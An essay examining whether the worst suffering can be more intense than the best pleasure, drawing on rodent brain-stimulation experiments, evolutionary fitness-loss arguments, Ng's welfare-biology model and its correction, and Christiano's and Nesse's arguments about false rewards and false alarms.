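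In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) put rats in a chamber with an electrified rod and used a laser to stimulate each rat's central amygdala whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod. Ordinary rats touch such a rod once or twice and then stay away, but the stimulated rats kept returning, and some chewed it. In a follow-up, *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) recorded about 14 shocks per session in stimulated rats and fewer than two in the others. The stimulated rats also climbed over a barrier to reach the rod.

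The shocks probably still hurt. The rats flinched, but this is weak evidence because Corder and colleagues' mice also pulled their paws away when the cells for unpleasantness were off. Stronger evidence is that the rats began to avoid the rod almost as soon as the laser stopped. They also had no special interest in a harmless rod that came with the same stimulation, so they weren't just tolerating shocks to get the laser. In a setting where rats could not control the shocks, the stimulation made them more fearful.

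Shriver could reply that these rats did want to avoid the shocks, but the laser gave them a stronger desire to approach the rod, just as the prisoner's loyalty outweighs his wish for relief. That would fit everything the rats did, but their behaviour can't confirm his claim either, because any animal that approaches something painful could have a hidden desire to avoid it.

### What the argument implies for well-being

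Shriver thinks the link between suffering and desire makes suffering easier to compare between people, because the strength of someone's wish to escape indicates how bad they feel. Pleasure is harder to compare. One person might get a lot of pleasure from cake without much wanting a slice, while another badly wants a slice but barely enjoys it, and it isn't obvious which of them would benefit more from having one.

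He also suggests that perhaps no amount of pleasure, however many people enjoy it, can justify causing someone intense suffering. He would still allow painful animal experiments that prevent greater suffering, but not ones that only produce a nicer cosmetic.

This conclusion may be right, but a difference in mechanism isn't enough to support it, so it needs a moral argument. Hunger and cold involve different systems in the body, yet a hungry, cold person can still say which is bothering them more. Shriver accepts something like this within a single life. People often decide that a party is worth tomorrow's hangover, and he takes this as a reason to reject the view that pleasure and pain can't be weighed against each other.

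Peak asymmetry doesn't follow either. If pleasure and suffering come from separate systems, we have no reason to expect their limits to be equally far from neutral, but we also can't tell which limit is further away. Shriver's argument is more useful as a warning about method. If he is right, an animal's effort to escape something is better evidence of suffering than its effort to get something is of pleasure.

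### Pain that gets in its own way

*Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* (2025) gives a different explanation of why pain might do more harm than an equal quantity of pleasure does good. On this account, pain is partly self-defeating, because it motivates us to pursue a goal while distracting us from pursuing it. Someone with a terrible toothache urgently wants to find a dentist, but the pain makes it hard to read the opening hours. Some pleasures have the same defect. According to the article, the defect is almost unavoidable in any system that has to alert us to problems and make us look for solutions, because a signal that is easy to ignore would not work.

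*Pain's Evils* makes the related argument that pain undermines self-control. It also counts the fear, helplessness and depression that can come with a pain as part of that pain. If so, a mouse avoiding a hot floor may be a poor model of a patient's chronic pain.

Both accounts seem true to ordinary experience. Few people work well with a migraine, while a pleasant mood rarely stops anyone from working. But the 2025 article compares equal quantities of pain and pleasure, so the difference it explains would exist even if the two had the same range. The harm it describes is also instrumental, meaning it comes from what pain stops us from doing. A bedridden patient with nothing to do would lose less in this way, but the pain could feel just as bad.

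### Animals that endure pain for brain stimulation

The best-known animal evidence against peak asymmetry comes from experiments in which animals stimulate their own brains. In the 1950s, James Olds found that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach a lever that stimulated certain parts of their brains. In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy let rats press for either food or brain stimulation for a short period each day, and some chose so much stimulation that they starved. One possible explanation for why the rats accepted pain and hunger is that the stimulation felt extraordinarily good.

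Newer experiments stimulate dopamine neurons directly. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) found that mice would press a lever for this stimulation and did not slow down the way mice pressing for food do once they have had enough.

But many animals prefer an ordinary treat to direct brain stimulation. In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) let 68 mice choose between a drop of fatty liquid and two brief bursts of dopamine stimulation. About 40% preferred the fat, 19% preferred the stimulation and the rest had no clear preference. Then 27 of the mice chose between the fat and 30 bursts. About half of the 27 switched to the stimulation and a quarter had preferred it all along, but 22% still chose the fat.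 These mice weren't especially hungry, so the fat was a treat, not a necessity.

Pascoli and colleagues also measured dopamine while the mice were learning about each reward. A mouse's later choices correlated (0.55) with how much dopamine it released at the signal that a reward was available, but not with how much it released when the reward arrived. This fits the idea that the mice were choosing what they most wanted. It isn't evidence that the stimulation felt better than the fat, and Robinson and Berridge's experiments leave little reason to assume that stimulating dopamine neurons produces much pleasure. Olds's electrodes were less selective and may have activated other cells, so his rats could have felt pleasure. We can't tell from their willingness to cross the grid, because strong wanting would have had the same effect.

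### How far dopamine neurons can rise and fall

Some people take the firing rates of dopamine neurons as another sign that the positive range is larger. A typical dopamine neuron fires about five times a second at rest. An unexpected reward can briefly raise this to 20 or more, while a disappointment can lower it only to zero. If firing rates measured valence, with the resting rate as neutral, the best feeling would be at least three times as far from neutral as the worst.

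Some evidence links dopamine to value. *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* (2025) reports that rats' dopamine response to a sugar solution was larger when they preferred it and smaller after they learned to dislike it.

But the resting rate isn't the same as the neutral point, because dopamine neurons mainly respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In Pascoli and colleagues' experiment, the neurons stopped responding to the drop of fat once the mice had learned when it would come, though the mice kept licking it up and presumably still enjoyed it. By the same logic, a torture victim's dopamine neurons might fire at close to their resting rate if the pain was exactly as bad as the victim expected.

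A dopamine neuron can also stay silent for longer after a worse disappointment, so the fact that its firing rate can't fall below zero doesn't limit how large a disappointment it can signal. Much of the activity behind suffering happens in other cells, such as those that Corder and colleagues switched off in the amygdala. The firing range of dopamine neurons is therefore no reason to think that pleasure can be more intense than pain, though it may matter for how animals learn.

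### Trading pain for rewards

Animals also accept pain for natural rewards. In a 2022 experiment by Matilda Gibbons and colleagues, bumblebees could drink from painfully hot feeders or cooler ones. They mostly avoided the hot feeders when all the feeders were equally sweet, but used them more when the cooler ones held weaker sugar water. The bees were weighing the heat against the sugar and not just reacting by reflex, though this doesn't show whether they felt anything.

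In principle, trade-offs like this could give an exchange rate between reward and pain. If an animal is equally willing to take or leave a reward that comes with a certain shock, the reward and the shock motivate it equally. A researcher could then increase both to see whether the greatest reward ever outweighed the worst pain, which would be like offering a person five minutes of bliss for five minutes of agony.

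Existing experiments fall far short of comparing the worst suffering with the best pleasure. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained mice to poke their noses into a hole to stimulate their dopamine neurons. They then gave the mice a half-second shock to the feet with every third stimulation. Some mice soon stopped, while others continued. The shock was only 0.2 milliamps, and a mouse that accepts it might refuse a much stronger one.

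The experiment also shows a problem with using such choices to measure pleasure, because the mice that carried on may have been less disturbed by the pain rather than getting more pleasure from the stimulation. Before the shocks began, they had worked no harder for the stimulation than the mice that gave up, so they don't seem to have wanted it more. But they responded less to the shock in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps animals defend themselves. Mice that had given up became more willing to put up with shocks when the researchers suppressed this region.

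### From brain activity to intensity

Brain research has shown that pleasure and pain depend on partly different mechanisms and affect behaviour in different ways. Researchers can't yet use brain activity to measure the strength of both feelings on the same scale.

Corder and colleagues' recordings show how easily a comparison of raw activity could mislead. About 24% of the active cells they observed responded to at least one of their painful stimuli, compared with 18% that responded to sugar water. This difference isn't good evidence that pain is the stronger experience, because the 24% combines the responses to heat, cold and pinpricks, which separately activated 15%, 13% and 13% of the cells, all fewer than the sugar water did. Even a fair count would only compare a pinprick with a sip of sugar water in one small part of a mouse's brain, and it would need the same calibration as Knutsson's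 hedonometer.

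## The evolutionary argument from the size of fitness losses

Evolutionary theory suggests a way to compare pain and pleasure without measuring either. Feelings presumably evolved because they led animals to do things that left them with more descendants. If so, we might infer how strong the worst and best feelings are from how much an animal can lose or gain. The best-known argument for peak asymmetry takes this route:

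1. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a single moment but can rarely gain as many in one.
2. The strength of a feeling is proportional to the change in fitness at stake, where fitness is an animal's expected contribution of offspring, or copies of its genes, to later generations.
3. The worst feelings are therefore stronger than the best.

Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, credits a version of this argument to Carl Shulman. The worst thing that can happen to an organism is to lose all its reproductive potential at once, while the best is some chance of starting one pregnancy, or a quick rise in power or status that may attract mates later. Tomasik accepts this explanation for evolved animals but doubts that it must hold for every possible mind.

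For example, a doe that can expect to raise three more fawns to adulthood loses all three if a wolf kills her. A successful mating might add only a tenth of a fawn to that number, since she would probably have found another mate within days. Death would then change her expected number of surviving fawns 30 times as much as the mating would. Food can have similarly unequal effects. For a small bird in winter, a day without food may be fatal, while a day with twice the usual amount only makes the night more comfortable. Groff and Ng suggest in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019) that this kind of risk could explain loss aversion, where it exists.

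### Gains and losses compared with what?

The researcher Katja Grace replies that outcomes are good or bad only in comparison with some default. If an animal meets a snake, being bitten is much worse than escaping, so escaping is better by exactly the same amount. We call the bite a disaster and the escape nothing special only because we assume that the animal would normally not be bitten.

Grace guesses that the default is roughly what the animal expects. In that case, good and bad surprises should cancel out over time, so if bad feelings tend to be stronger, they must also be rarer.

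Suppose an animal has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of being killed by a predator. Its future is worth 1,000 units of fitness if it survives the day and nothing if it doesn't, so in the morning its future is worth 999 units on average. By evening that value has usually risen to 1,000, a gain of 1, but on the day the predator succeeds it falls to zero, a loss of 999. Over 1,000 such days in the lives of many animals, 999 gains of 1 cancel one loss of 999. If feelings match these changes, they also add up to zero, even though the worst day is 999 times as far from neutral as an ordinary one.

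Grace was answering people who infer from the strength of suffering that the world must contain more suffering than pleasure. Her reply works well against them, but it concerns hedonic balance and doesn't refute peak asymmetry. It even gives a reason to expect peak asymmetry in this animal, because its catastrophes can cancel out so many good days only if they are extremely intense.

The same reasoning can produce the opposite result. In some species, a few males win most of the matings. Suppose a male has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of taking over a group of females, which would be worth 1,000 units, and otherwise gains nothing. He gains 1 unit a day on average. On 999 days out of 1,000 he ends up 1 unit below that average, and on the lucky day 999 units above it. These differences again add up to zero, but his best day is 999 times as far from neutral as an ordinary one.

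These males can still be killed, but an animal that dies loses only the offspring it could have expected to have. If an average male can expect two surviving offspring and a dominant one can expect 40, the average male would lose two by dying and gain 38 by becoming dominant. The premise that an animal can rarely gain as much as it can lose is therefore true of females but much less true of males. Taken literally, the argument implies that the worst suffering is stronger than the best pleasure in female elephant seals and weaker in males. This is hard to believe, because the two sexes share nearly all their genes and probably most of the mechanisms that produce their feelings.

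Grace also doubts that the default closely follows an individual's own expectations, since you can know about a dental appointment for months and still find it traumatic. The default may reflect what was normal for our ancestors. People have mostly changed their surroundings in ways they like, with less illness, cold and hard labour. Grace therefore expects human lives to contain more joy than suffering now, which is also a claim about hedonic balance.

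### What it costs to feel something

It isn't obvious why the neutral point should be near what an animal expects. Buck Shlegeris suggests an answer based on cost, in a blog post he presents as speculation.

He imagines training a robot to collect litter. He can reward it with chocolates or punish it with lumps of coal. Each chocolate or lump of coal costs $1, and the robot dislikes a lump of coal exactly as much as it likes a chocolate. Each day, it is equally likely to bring home 10, 11 or 13 pieces of litter. Giving it one chocolate per piece would cost $34 over three days, one with each result. But the robot learns from the differences between rewards, so he can subtract the same amount from each reward. If he subtracts 10, the robot gets nothing, one chocolate or three chocolates, which costs $4. If he subtracts 11, it gets one lump of coal, nothing or two chocolates, which costs $3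 and is the cheapest scheme.

Setting zero at the median, the middle result, uses the fewest lumps of coal and chocolates in total. This robot's best day is twice as far from neutral as its worst because its best result is twice as far from the median. If it brought home 8, 11 or 12 pieces instead, it would get three lumps of coal on its worst day and one chocolate on its best.

Strong feelings may also carry a disproportionately larger penalty than weak ones. Shlegeris considers penalties that rise with the square, or another power, of a feeling's size. The table applies this to the animal with a 1 in 1,000 daily risk of death. Its two kinds of day always differ by 1,000 units, and the neutral point is set to minimize the average penalty.

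| Cost of a feeling of size x | Ordinary day | Worst day | Total over 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| x² | +1 | −999 | 0 |
| x⁴ | +91 | −909 | about +90,000 |

The middle row matches the example based on Grace's reply. In the other rows, the total is clearly negative or hugely positive, but the worst day is always much further from neutral than the ordinary one. So if these models are roughly right, the rarity of disasters is some evidence about how intense they feel, but we can't calculate the total without knowing how much of a burden feelings are to the animal.

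There may also be other reasons that animals feel both pleasure and pain. Tomasik points out that making fire painful is a simpler way to keep an animal away from it than making everything else more pleasant. He also discusses Len Schubert's example of a robot that learns only from pleasure. The robot may injure itself on purpose if it enjoys looking after an injured leg, or look for danger to escape from if it enjoys avoiding injury.

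Tomasik also suggests that separate systems for pleasure and pain could save energy. A single system would have to be moderately active in a neutral state so that its activity could fall to signal pain, whereas two systems could both have low activity most of the time. Like Shriver's two systems, these could have different limits.

### Ng's model and its correction

Shlegeris took the idea of costly feelings from Ng's *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), which is about whether animals in the wild experience more suffering than enjoyment. Ng was struck by how many wild animals die young. An American lobster lays about 8,500 eggs at a time and a common scallop about two million, yet in a stable population only about one daughter per mother survives to breed.

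Ng wondered why starving animals suffer at all, when they could just enjoy starving less than eating. He proposed that each extra unit of feeling uses more of an animal's resources than the last. If so, moderate pain for failure and moderate pleasure for success use fewer resources than extreme pleasure for success and no feeling for failure, even though the difference in feeling between success and failure is the same.

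In his model, each animal either succeeds in reproducing and feels enjoyment E, or fails and feels suffering S. For every success there are n failures. Producing the enjoyment costs C_E and producing the suffering costs C_S, and Ng assumes that the same spending buys the same intensity of either. An animal's incentive to try is the difference between success and failure, which is E + S. Natural selection makes this as large as possible within a fixed budget:

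C_E + nC_S = constant

The best division of the budget satisfies this condition, where E′ and S′ are the extra feeling that one more unit of spending would buy:

nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

Suffering burdens a species more when failure is common, because it occurs n times for each success. The model therefore predicts that when failures outnumber successes, each failure causes less suffering than each success brings enjoyment. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species. But he concluded, partly from a diagram, that total suffering would still exceed total enjoyment because failures are so much more frequent. He named this conclusion the Buddhist Premise.

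Twenty-four years later, Zach Groff and Ng himself found that the conclusion doesn't follow. If intensity rises with the 3/4 power of the resources used to produce it, the model gives E = n³S. With two failures for each success, the success is eight times as intense as each failure, so total enjoyment is four times total suffering. If intensity rises with the 1/4 power, each failure is about 0.79 times as intense as the success, so the two failures together outweigh it. The dividing line is a power of 1/2, meaning that the resources needed rise with the square of intensity. At that power, total suffering equals total enjoyment, as in the middle row of the table above.

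More generally, Groff and Ng show that suffering exceeds enjoyment if the square of the function relating intensity to cost is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly. Nobody knows whether this is true of real animals. Groff and Ng also try a logarithmic function because perception is often logarithmic. For example, people can tell a 10-centimetre line from an 11-centimetre one about as easily as a 100-centimetre line from a 110-centimetre one.

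This function can also give either answer. Suppose that intensity is ln(C + 1) and that nine animals fail for each one that succeeds. With an average budget of 1 unit per animal, success has an intensity of 2.30 and each failure 0.11, so the nine failures total 0.95 and enjoyment exceeds suffering. With an average budget of 9, success has an intensity of 3.91 and each failure 1.71, so the failures total 15.4 and suffering exceeds enjoyment. Groff and Ng suggest that a larger budget might correspond to more intense experience. If so, animals that feel more intensely would tend to have more suffering than enjoyment.

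However, the correction did not change what the model implies about peaks. In both examples, success is about 2.2 units more intense than failure. In every version with symmetrical costs, the rarer outcome is more intense, whether it is good or bad.

The model is a poor guide to peak asymmetry because its prediction depends on whether we count outcomes by lifetime or by day. Most wild animals fail over a lifetime, so success should feel stronger than failure. But disasters are rare on any given day, so they should feel stronger than ordinary good events. We can't determine from the model whether feelings evolved to reward whole lives or separate days, though separate days seem more realistic, since an animal has to decide what to do now.

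In a note on his blog post about the correction, *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?* (2019), Groff warns that both the original and corrected models are probably deeply flawed. One of his reasons is that evolution builds on what already exists and can't start again with a better design.

*Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (Gloor, 2026) gives more specific reasons to distrust the idea that common suffering must be mild. Most baby sea turtles die early, but those that survive may live for another 50 to 80 years and need their limbs throughout. They benefit from pain that teaches them to avoid injury, and that pain is unlikely to have evolved to start only after the dangerous early period. Gloor finds the idea more plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little time to use what pain might teach them.

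Hunger is another exception. It can't fade just because an animal is hungry most of the time, since an animal that got used to hunger would stop looking for food. Other suffering, such as the pain from internal parasites that the host can't remove, has no useful function. These objections seem right, and they weaken any inference from how often something happens to how intense it feels, but they don't show that the worst suffering is stronger than the best pleasure.

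### Whether feelings match the stakes

The fitness-loss argument works only if the strength of feelings is proportional to the fitness at stake, and a lot of evidence suggests that it isn't. Tomasik observes that burning to death feels far worse than freezing to death, which feels far worse than dying of a heart attack during the night, even though all three end an animal's reproduction.

His explanation is that pain mostly helps animals avoid particular kinds of damage, and death is only one result of that damage. Fire destroys tissue quickly, so even brief contact has to hurt a lot. Cold does harm more slowly, and our ancestors sometimes needed to hunt in the snow, so cold did not have to hurt as much. Once a fire becomes fatal, there is little selection pressure to reduce the pain. People can suffocate painlessly in pure nitrogen, which our ancestors almost never encountered. Some burrowing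 mammals find it unpleasant, probably because a lack of oxygen was a more common danger for them.

Pain and fitness loss are also mismatched in cases involving fertility. A silent infection that leaves a young woman infertile may destroy most of her fitness without hurting at all, while a kidney stone can be agonising in someone who will have no more children. Old animals can suffer badly from arthritis, as Gloor notes, although it makes little difference to how many offspring they leave. If a turtle hatchling has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching adulthood, its death is only 1/500 as large a fitness loss as the death of a young adult. On a strict reading of the argument, being killed by a gull should therefore barely hurt the hatchling.

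A defender could say that feelings match the stakes only on average, because they respond to signs that were reliable in the past. That is more plausible, but it no longer supports the calculation that made the argument seem powerful. Even if a wolf matters 30 times as much to a doe's fitness as a mating, her fear of the wolf may not be 30 times as intense as her pleasure in mating.

The economists Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, give a theoretical reason to expect a poor match. They treat happiness as a tool for ranking choices. Because the brain is finite, happiness has an upper and a lower limit, and a person can't tell apart two options whose expected happiness differs by less than some minimum. Given these limits, Rayo and Becker work out how happiness should depend on results to produce the best choices.

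Suppose a forager can search one of two hillsides, which yield 20 and 21 pieces of fruit on average, with luck typically changing the result by about four pieces. If her happiness rises steadily from its lowest level at no fruit to its highest at 100 pieces, the better hillside raises her average happiness by only 1% of its range, and she may not notice. If her happiness instead jumps from lowest to highest at 20.5 pieces, she gets above that point about 55% of the time on the better hillside and about 45% on the other. Her average happiness then differs by 10% of its range, which is much easier to notice.

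In Rayo and Becker's model, this sudden jump is the best possible design, and it moves as the person's prospects change. Someone who falls slightly short of a good result would feel as bad as someone who loses everything. Nobody's feelings are like that, and Rayo and Becker describe the jump as the extreme version of an S-shaped curve. But the model shows why a mind with a limited range of feeling might use most of it on close decisions. A forager needs fine distinctions to choose between two hillsides, but not to see that a lion is dangerous.

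The model doesn't show whether the worst feeling is further from neutral than the best. Rayo and Becker take the limits as given and, for convenience, set them at 0 and 1, with no neutral point between them. They say that wider limits would improve people's choices but would probably use more of the brain's resources. On this view, how far suffering can go depends partly on how much of those resources a wider range would use, so the size of the greatest possible loss can't determine it alone.

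A feeling also only needs to be strong enough to change what an animal does. If a gazelle's hunger has a strength of 5 and nothing else is competing for its attention, fear with a strength of 6 will make it run from a lion just as surely as fear with a strength of 600.

The exception is when animals weigh risks. Suppose a rabbit can cross a field to reach clover worth 2 units, with a 1% chance that a hawk will catch it. If capture feels like −6, crossing is worth about +1.9 on average and the rabbit goes. But if capture actually reduces its fitness by 2,000 units, crossing is worth about −18 and the rabbit should stay. A rabbit that calculated like this would need its worst feeling to match the size of the fitness loss. But an inborn fear of open ground would also keep it at home, and few rabbits survive capture to learn from how it felt. This makes the argument more convincing for fear of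 a disaster than for the pain of the disaster itself.

### Extreme pain in simple animals

If mild pain is usually enough to guide behaviour, it is puzzling that agony evolved at all. Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim, who study animal welfare, have tried to identify when its benefits would outweigh its disadvantages. Agony may help by overriding everything else, since an animal with a serious wound may need to stop feeding, mating or defending its territory immediately. Extreme pain might also help a long-lived animal distinguish a minor danger from a severe one.

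Alonso and Schuck-Paim, however, point to the harm strong distress can do to the whole body. It triggers stress responses that can interfere with feeding, reproduction and immunity if they last. They also distinguish the range of feeling from its resolution, the number of levels an animal can tell apart. An animal could get its priorities right by having more levels within a narrow range, without ever feeling agony. A short-lived animal with few options would also have fewer chances to benefit from intense pain.

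*Might intense agony be widespread* argues that even shrimp and insects may suffer intensely. It cites Richard Dawkins's suggestion that a simpler animal may need more pain to learn the same lesson. It also notes that lobsters struggle when boiled alive, much as a human would.

According to one reply to the essay, a violent reaction doesn't require a violent feeling, because a weak feeling could trigger it if the animal's threshold for reacting is low. Another reader observes that if every feeling became a thousand times weaker, all choices would stay the same. This is a good reason not to judge the strength of a shrimp's pain from its behaviour alone. But it doesn't affect peak asymmetry, because weakening every feeling equally leaves the ratio between the worst and best feelings unchanged.

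Published estimates reflect this uncertainty and can differ more than a thousandfold. The same reader lists three estimates from a book edited by the philosopher Bob Fischer. They put the range of a shrimp's feelings at 40%, 6.6% or 0.035% of a human's, depending on the model.

Alonso and Schuck-Paim's reasoning makes extreme pain in simple animals less likely only if feeling pain more intensely itself reduces fitness. Two animals might both put escape from starvation above everything else, while one of them feels starvation much more intensely. If the extra intensity did not reduce that animal's fitness, natural selection would not act against it. Nobody has measured this effect of intensity on fitness in any animal.

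This research is mostly about pain, but the same reasoning applies to pleasure. Intense pleasure could also override everything else when an animal has a rare opportunity. Gloor mentions reports of praying mantises that kept feeding or mating despite severe injuries, though he notes that the reports are mostly anecdotal and that the insects may have been suppressing their pain.

Dangers seem more likely than opportunities to need an immediate response. An animal may die if it ignores a predator for ten seconds, but it may find another mate tomorrow if it ignores one today. I think this difference in urgency is the best reason to take the fitness-loss argument seriously, since it doesn't require feelings to be proportional to the stakes. It supports a modest peak asymmetry in many animals, but it is weaker for a male whose only chance to mate may be gone in a minute.

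## The evolutionary argument from the cost of false rewards

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives another evolutionary explanation for why extreme suffering seems easier to create than extreme happiness. He accepts that an animal can usually lose more fitness in a moment than it can gain, and that maiming an animal is easier than making its life go well. But he thinks a third reason, which concerns mistakes in what feels good, is at least as important.

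He starts with how hard it is to imagine a very good future. People get bored, and many dislike the idea of joy that never varies, even if it wouldn't bore them. They also want their joy to come from something real and meaningful. Suffering doesn't have these requirements, since the tenth burn of the day still hurts, whether or not it means anything.

### Why false rewards do more damage than false punishments

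Christiano's explanation comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to repeat whatever brings it reward. An animal's feelings should steer it towards fitness in the same way, but they can be wrong, making a harmless act feel bad or a useless one feel good.

Suppose an animal can eat berries, eat nuts or lick a stone, which are worth 10, 9 and 0 units of fitness each time. It tries each once, then repeats whichever felt best until it has made 1,000 choices. The table shows the result when one option feels 20 units better or worse than it should.

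| Error | What the animal settles on | Total fitness gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | Berries | 9,989 |
| Nuts feel 20 units too bad | Berries | 9,989 |
| Berries feel 20 units too bad | Nuts | 8,992 |
| The stone feels 20 units too good | Licking the stone | 19 |

If the animal wrongly dislikes nuts, it makes no difference, because it would have chosen berries anyway. If it wrongly dislikes berries, it loses about 10%. But if licking the stone feels too good, it keeps licking until it starves.

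False rewards are dangerous even when they are rare, because the animal seeks them out. If an animal has 1,000 possible actions, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being falsely rewarding, there is a 63% chance that at least one is falsely rewarding, and an animal that explores enough will find it. If each action also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being falsely punishing, the chance that the best action is falsely punishing is only 0.1%, and the animal can then take the second best instead.

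A missing punishment is similar to a false reward. An animal that could numb an injured leg without healing it would keep numbing it and walking on it. Natural selection should therefore also make pain hard to switch off.

Animals that were fooled by false rewards would have left fewer descendants, so any protection against them would have spread. Christiano suggests that boredom and a distaste for meaningless pleasure are such protections. If each repetition in a row feels half as good as the last, the third lick of the stone gives only 5 units, and the animal goes back to the berries. When it tires of berries, it can eat nuts, which are nearly as good, so boredom does it little harm. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes a similar effect in real animals, which respond less to a reward after receiving it repeatedly.

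Animals don't seek out suffering, so there was much less selection against states far more painful than they need to be. Someone trying to create lasting bliss has to overcome evolved defences against easy pleasure, while a torturer faces no equivalent obstacle.

The rats that starved while stimulating their own brains fit this account well, since none of their ancestors could have found that reward. But they also show a gap in it, because a false reward reduces fitness only if the animal pursues it, and wanting something is different from enjoying it. An intense pleasure that an animal had no way to seek out, such as the bliss of an ecstatic seizure, would do little harm by being pleasant, so there would have been no more selection pressure to limit it than to limit agony.

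Boredom also shortens pleasures without necessarily lowering their peak. A limit on how good anything can feel would support peak asymmetry more directly, and it could have evolved as protection against false rewards. If nothing could feel better than 10, the stone would only tie with the berries, and an animal that split its time between them would lose half its food instead of all of it. This is a plausible reason for pleasure to have a low limit, though nobody has shown that the limit evolved for this reason.

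Even then, the argument would not settle where the neutral point is. The animal, like Tomasik's simple learning agent, would behave the same way if every option felt 30 units worse.

### Why false alarms are common

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse has a better-known argument about lopsided errors, which concerns defences such as panic, vomiting and pain. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast is annoying, but one that stays silent during a fire is disastrous. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives a rule for when an animal should respond to a possible danger, assuming that the response protects it completely:

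p > C_R / C_D

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, C_R is the cost of responding, and C_D is the cost of failing to respond to a real danger. If running away uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should run from any noise that has more than a 1% chance of coming from a lion. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 escapes are unnecessary.

Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so the share of false alarms among all escapes is lower than among escapes from the faintest noise that justifies running. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse gives an example in which an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as running away, and the sounds of dangerous and harmless animals partly overlap. If the two kinds of sound are equally common, half of all escapes are false alarms. If only one sound in ten comes from a dangerous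 animal, the share rises to 89%.

This explains why fear is frequent, which matters for hedonic balance, but not why it should be intense. Like the hungry gazelle, the animal only needs enough fear to make it run. If intense fear is harmful, frequent false alarms are a reason to keep fear mild. If a more violent panic made each escape burn 1,000 calories instead of 100, the animal should not run until the chance of a lion reached 10%.

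Nesse treats pain differently because it comes in degrees. In *What's Your Law?* (2004), he proposes that a defence of this kind should increase until the harm it causes and the harm it fails to prevent add up to the smallest total. His later article illustrates this with a simple model, in which L is the level of the defence:

total cost = 0.05L + 1/(L + 0.1)

The first term is the loss caused by the defence itself, and the second is the harm that remains despite it. The total is lowest, at about 0.44, when the level of defence, L, is about 4.4. Three units less defence raises the total to 0.75, while three units more raises it only to 0.50. Because the body can't set its defences perfectly, it should err towards too much defence.

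In *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, Nesse and Schulkin (2019) apply this reasoning to pain. People born without the ability to feel pain damage their skin and joints and die early, while excessive pain usually does less harm to fitness. So pain may well be somewhat stronger than it needs to be. But the model does not support unlimited pain, because every extra unit also does some harm. Nesse also notes that some defences become catastrophic in excess, as when a high fever causes seizures, and for these it is better to respond too weakly than too strongly.

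### Whether anything limits pain

In the discussion of Christiano's essay, one reader went further and argued that there was no selection pressure to limit pain at all. If strong pain and extreme pain both make an animal do everything it can to avoid fire, extreme pain works no worse. It might even work better, because individuals differ in pain tolerance and extreme pain would work on all of them.

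This second point supports only a limited excess of pain. Nesse and Schulkin report that some genetic variants cause two- to threefold differences in sensitivity to pain. Suppose a burn must cause pain of intensity 50 to keep an animal out of the fire. If the least sensitive animals are to feel 50, animals three times as sensitive will feel 150. That is three times what they need, but this variation gives no reason for pain to reach 5,000.

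Another reader objected that extreme pain is disabling. A gazelle that collapses in agony when a lion bites its leg will die, while one that feels less may get away. Selection should therefore disfavor pain that stops an animal from acting.

A defender of the view that pain has no ceiling replied that there may be no easy way to cap extreme pain without also weakening the response to milder pain. But bodies can reduce pain. According to Nesse and Schulkin, endorphins, the brain's own painkillers, reduce sensitivity to pain when an animal is in severe danger and has to act despite its injuries. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* adds that vertebrates can adjust their sensitivity to pain at several points between the injury and the brain, and that the ability to regulate pain is widespread among animals.

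These mechanisms weaken the claim that nothing limits pain, but they don't always provide relief. They seem suited to emergencies, whereas an animal that has escaped may benefit from pain that keeps it still while it heals. Repeated pain can also make the body more sensitive. Nesse and Schulkin think this may protect animals in dangerous surroundings but can turn into a loop that produces chronic pain. As with fire, reducing the pain of injuries that were nearly always fatal had little benefit.

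Pain must also have a physical limit, because the body has a finite number of nerves. Once a brain devotes all its attention to escaping, more pain can't make it try harder. But the parts of the brain that respond to pain may stop working properly before the parts that feel it, so someone could feel much more pain than they can usefully act on. Nobody knows how far apart those two limits are. Pleasure must have a physical limit too, and we can't tell from the number of nerves whether the limit of pain or of pleasure is further from neutral.

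The argument is most convincing for torture. Torturers look for whatever hurts most, and they can keep the victim alive and unable to escape. Few animals would have faced this situation often enough for natural selection to affect how it felt. Torturers may be able to cause more pain than almost anything in nature does.

### Pleasures that fade and pains that last

If the main danger is false reward, we should expect lasting pleasures to fade more than lasting pains. If a splinter stopped hurting after an hour, for example, you would no longer have the pain to prompt you to take it out. The psychologist Nico Frijda proposed such a pattern in *The laws of emotion* (1988) as the law of hedonic asymmetry, under which pleasure depends on change and disappears with continuous satisfaction, while pain may persist for as long as bad conditions do. According to *Hedonic asymmetry*, an encyclopedia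 entry, his reason is that continuing adversity keeps violating a person's goals and so keeps the emotion active.

One reader of Christiano's essay objected that adaptation works in both directions, so neither kind of error would last long. Another explanation for adaptation doesn't involve false rewards. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) simulated agents whose reward depended partly on how an outcome compared with their expectations and aspirations. These agents were less happy than agents rewarded only for the outcome itself, but they learned faster and did better in many environments. Their dissatisfaction made them try new actions.

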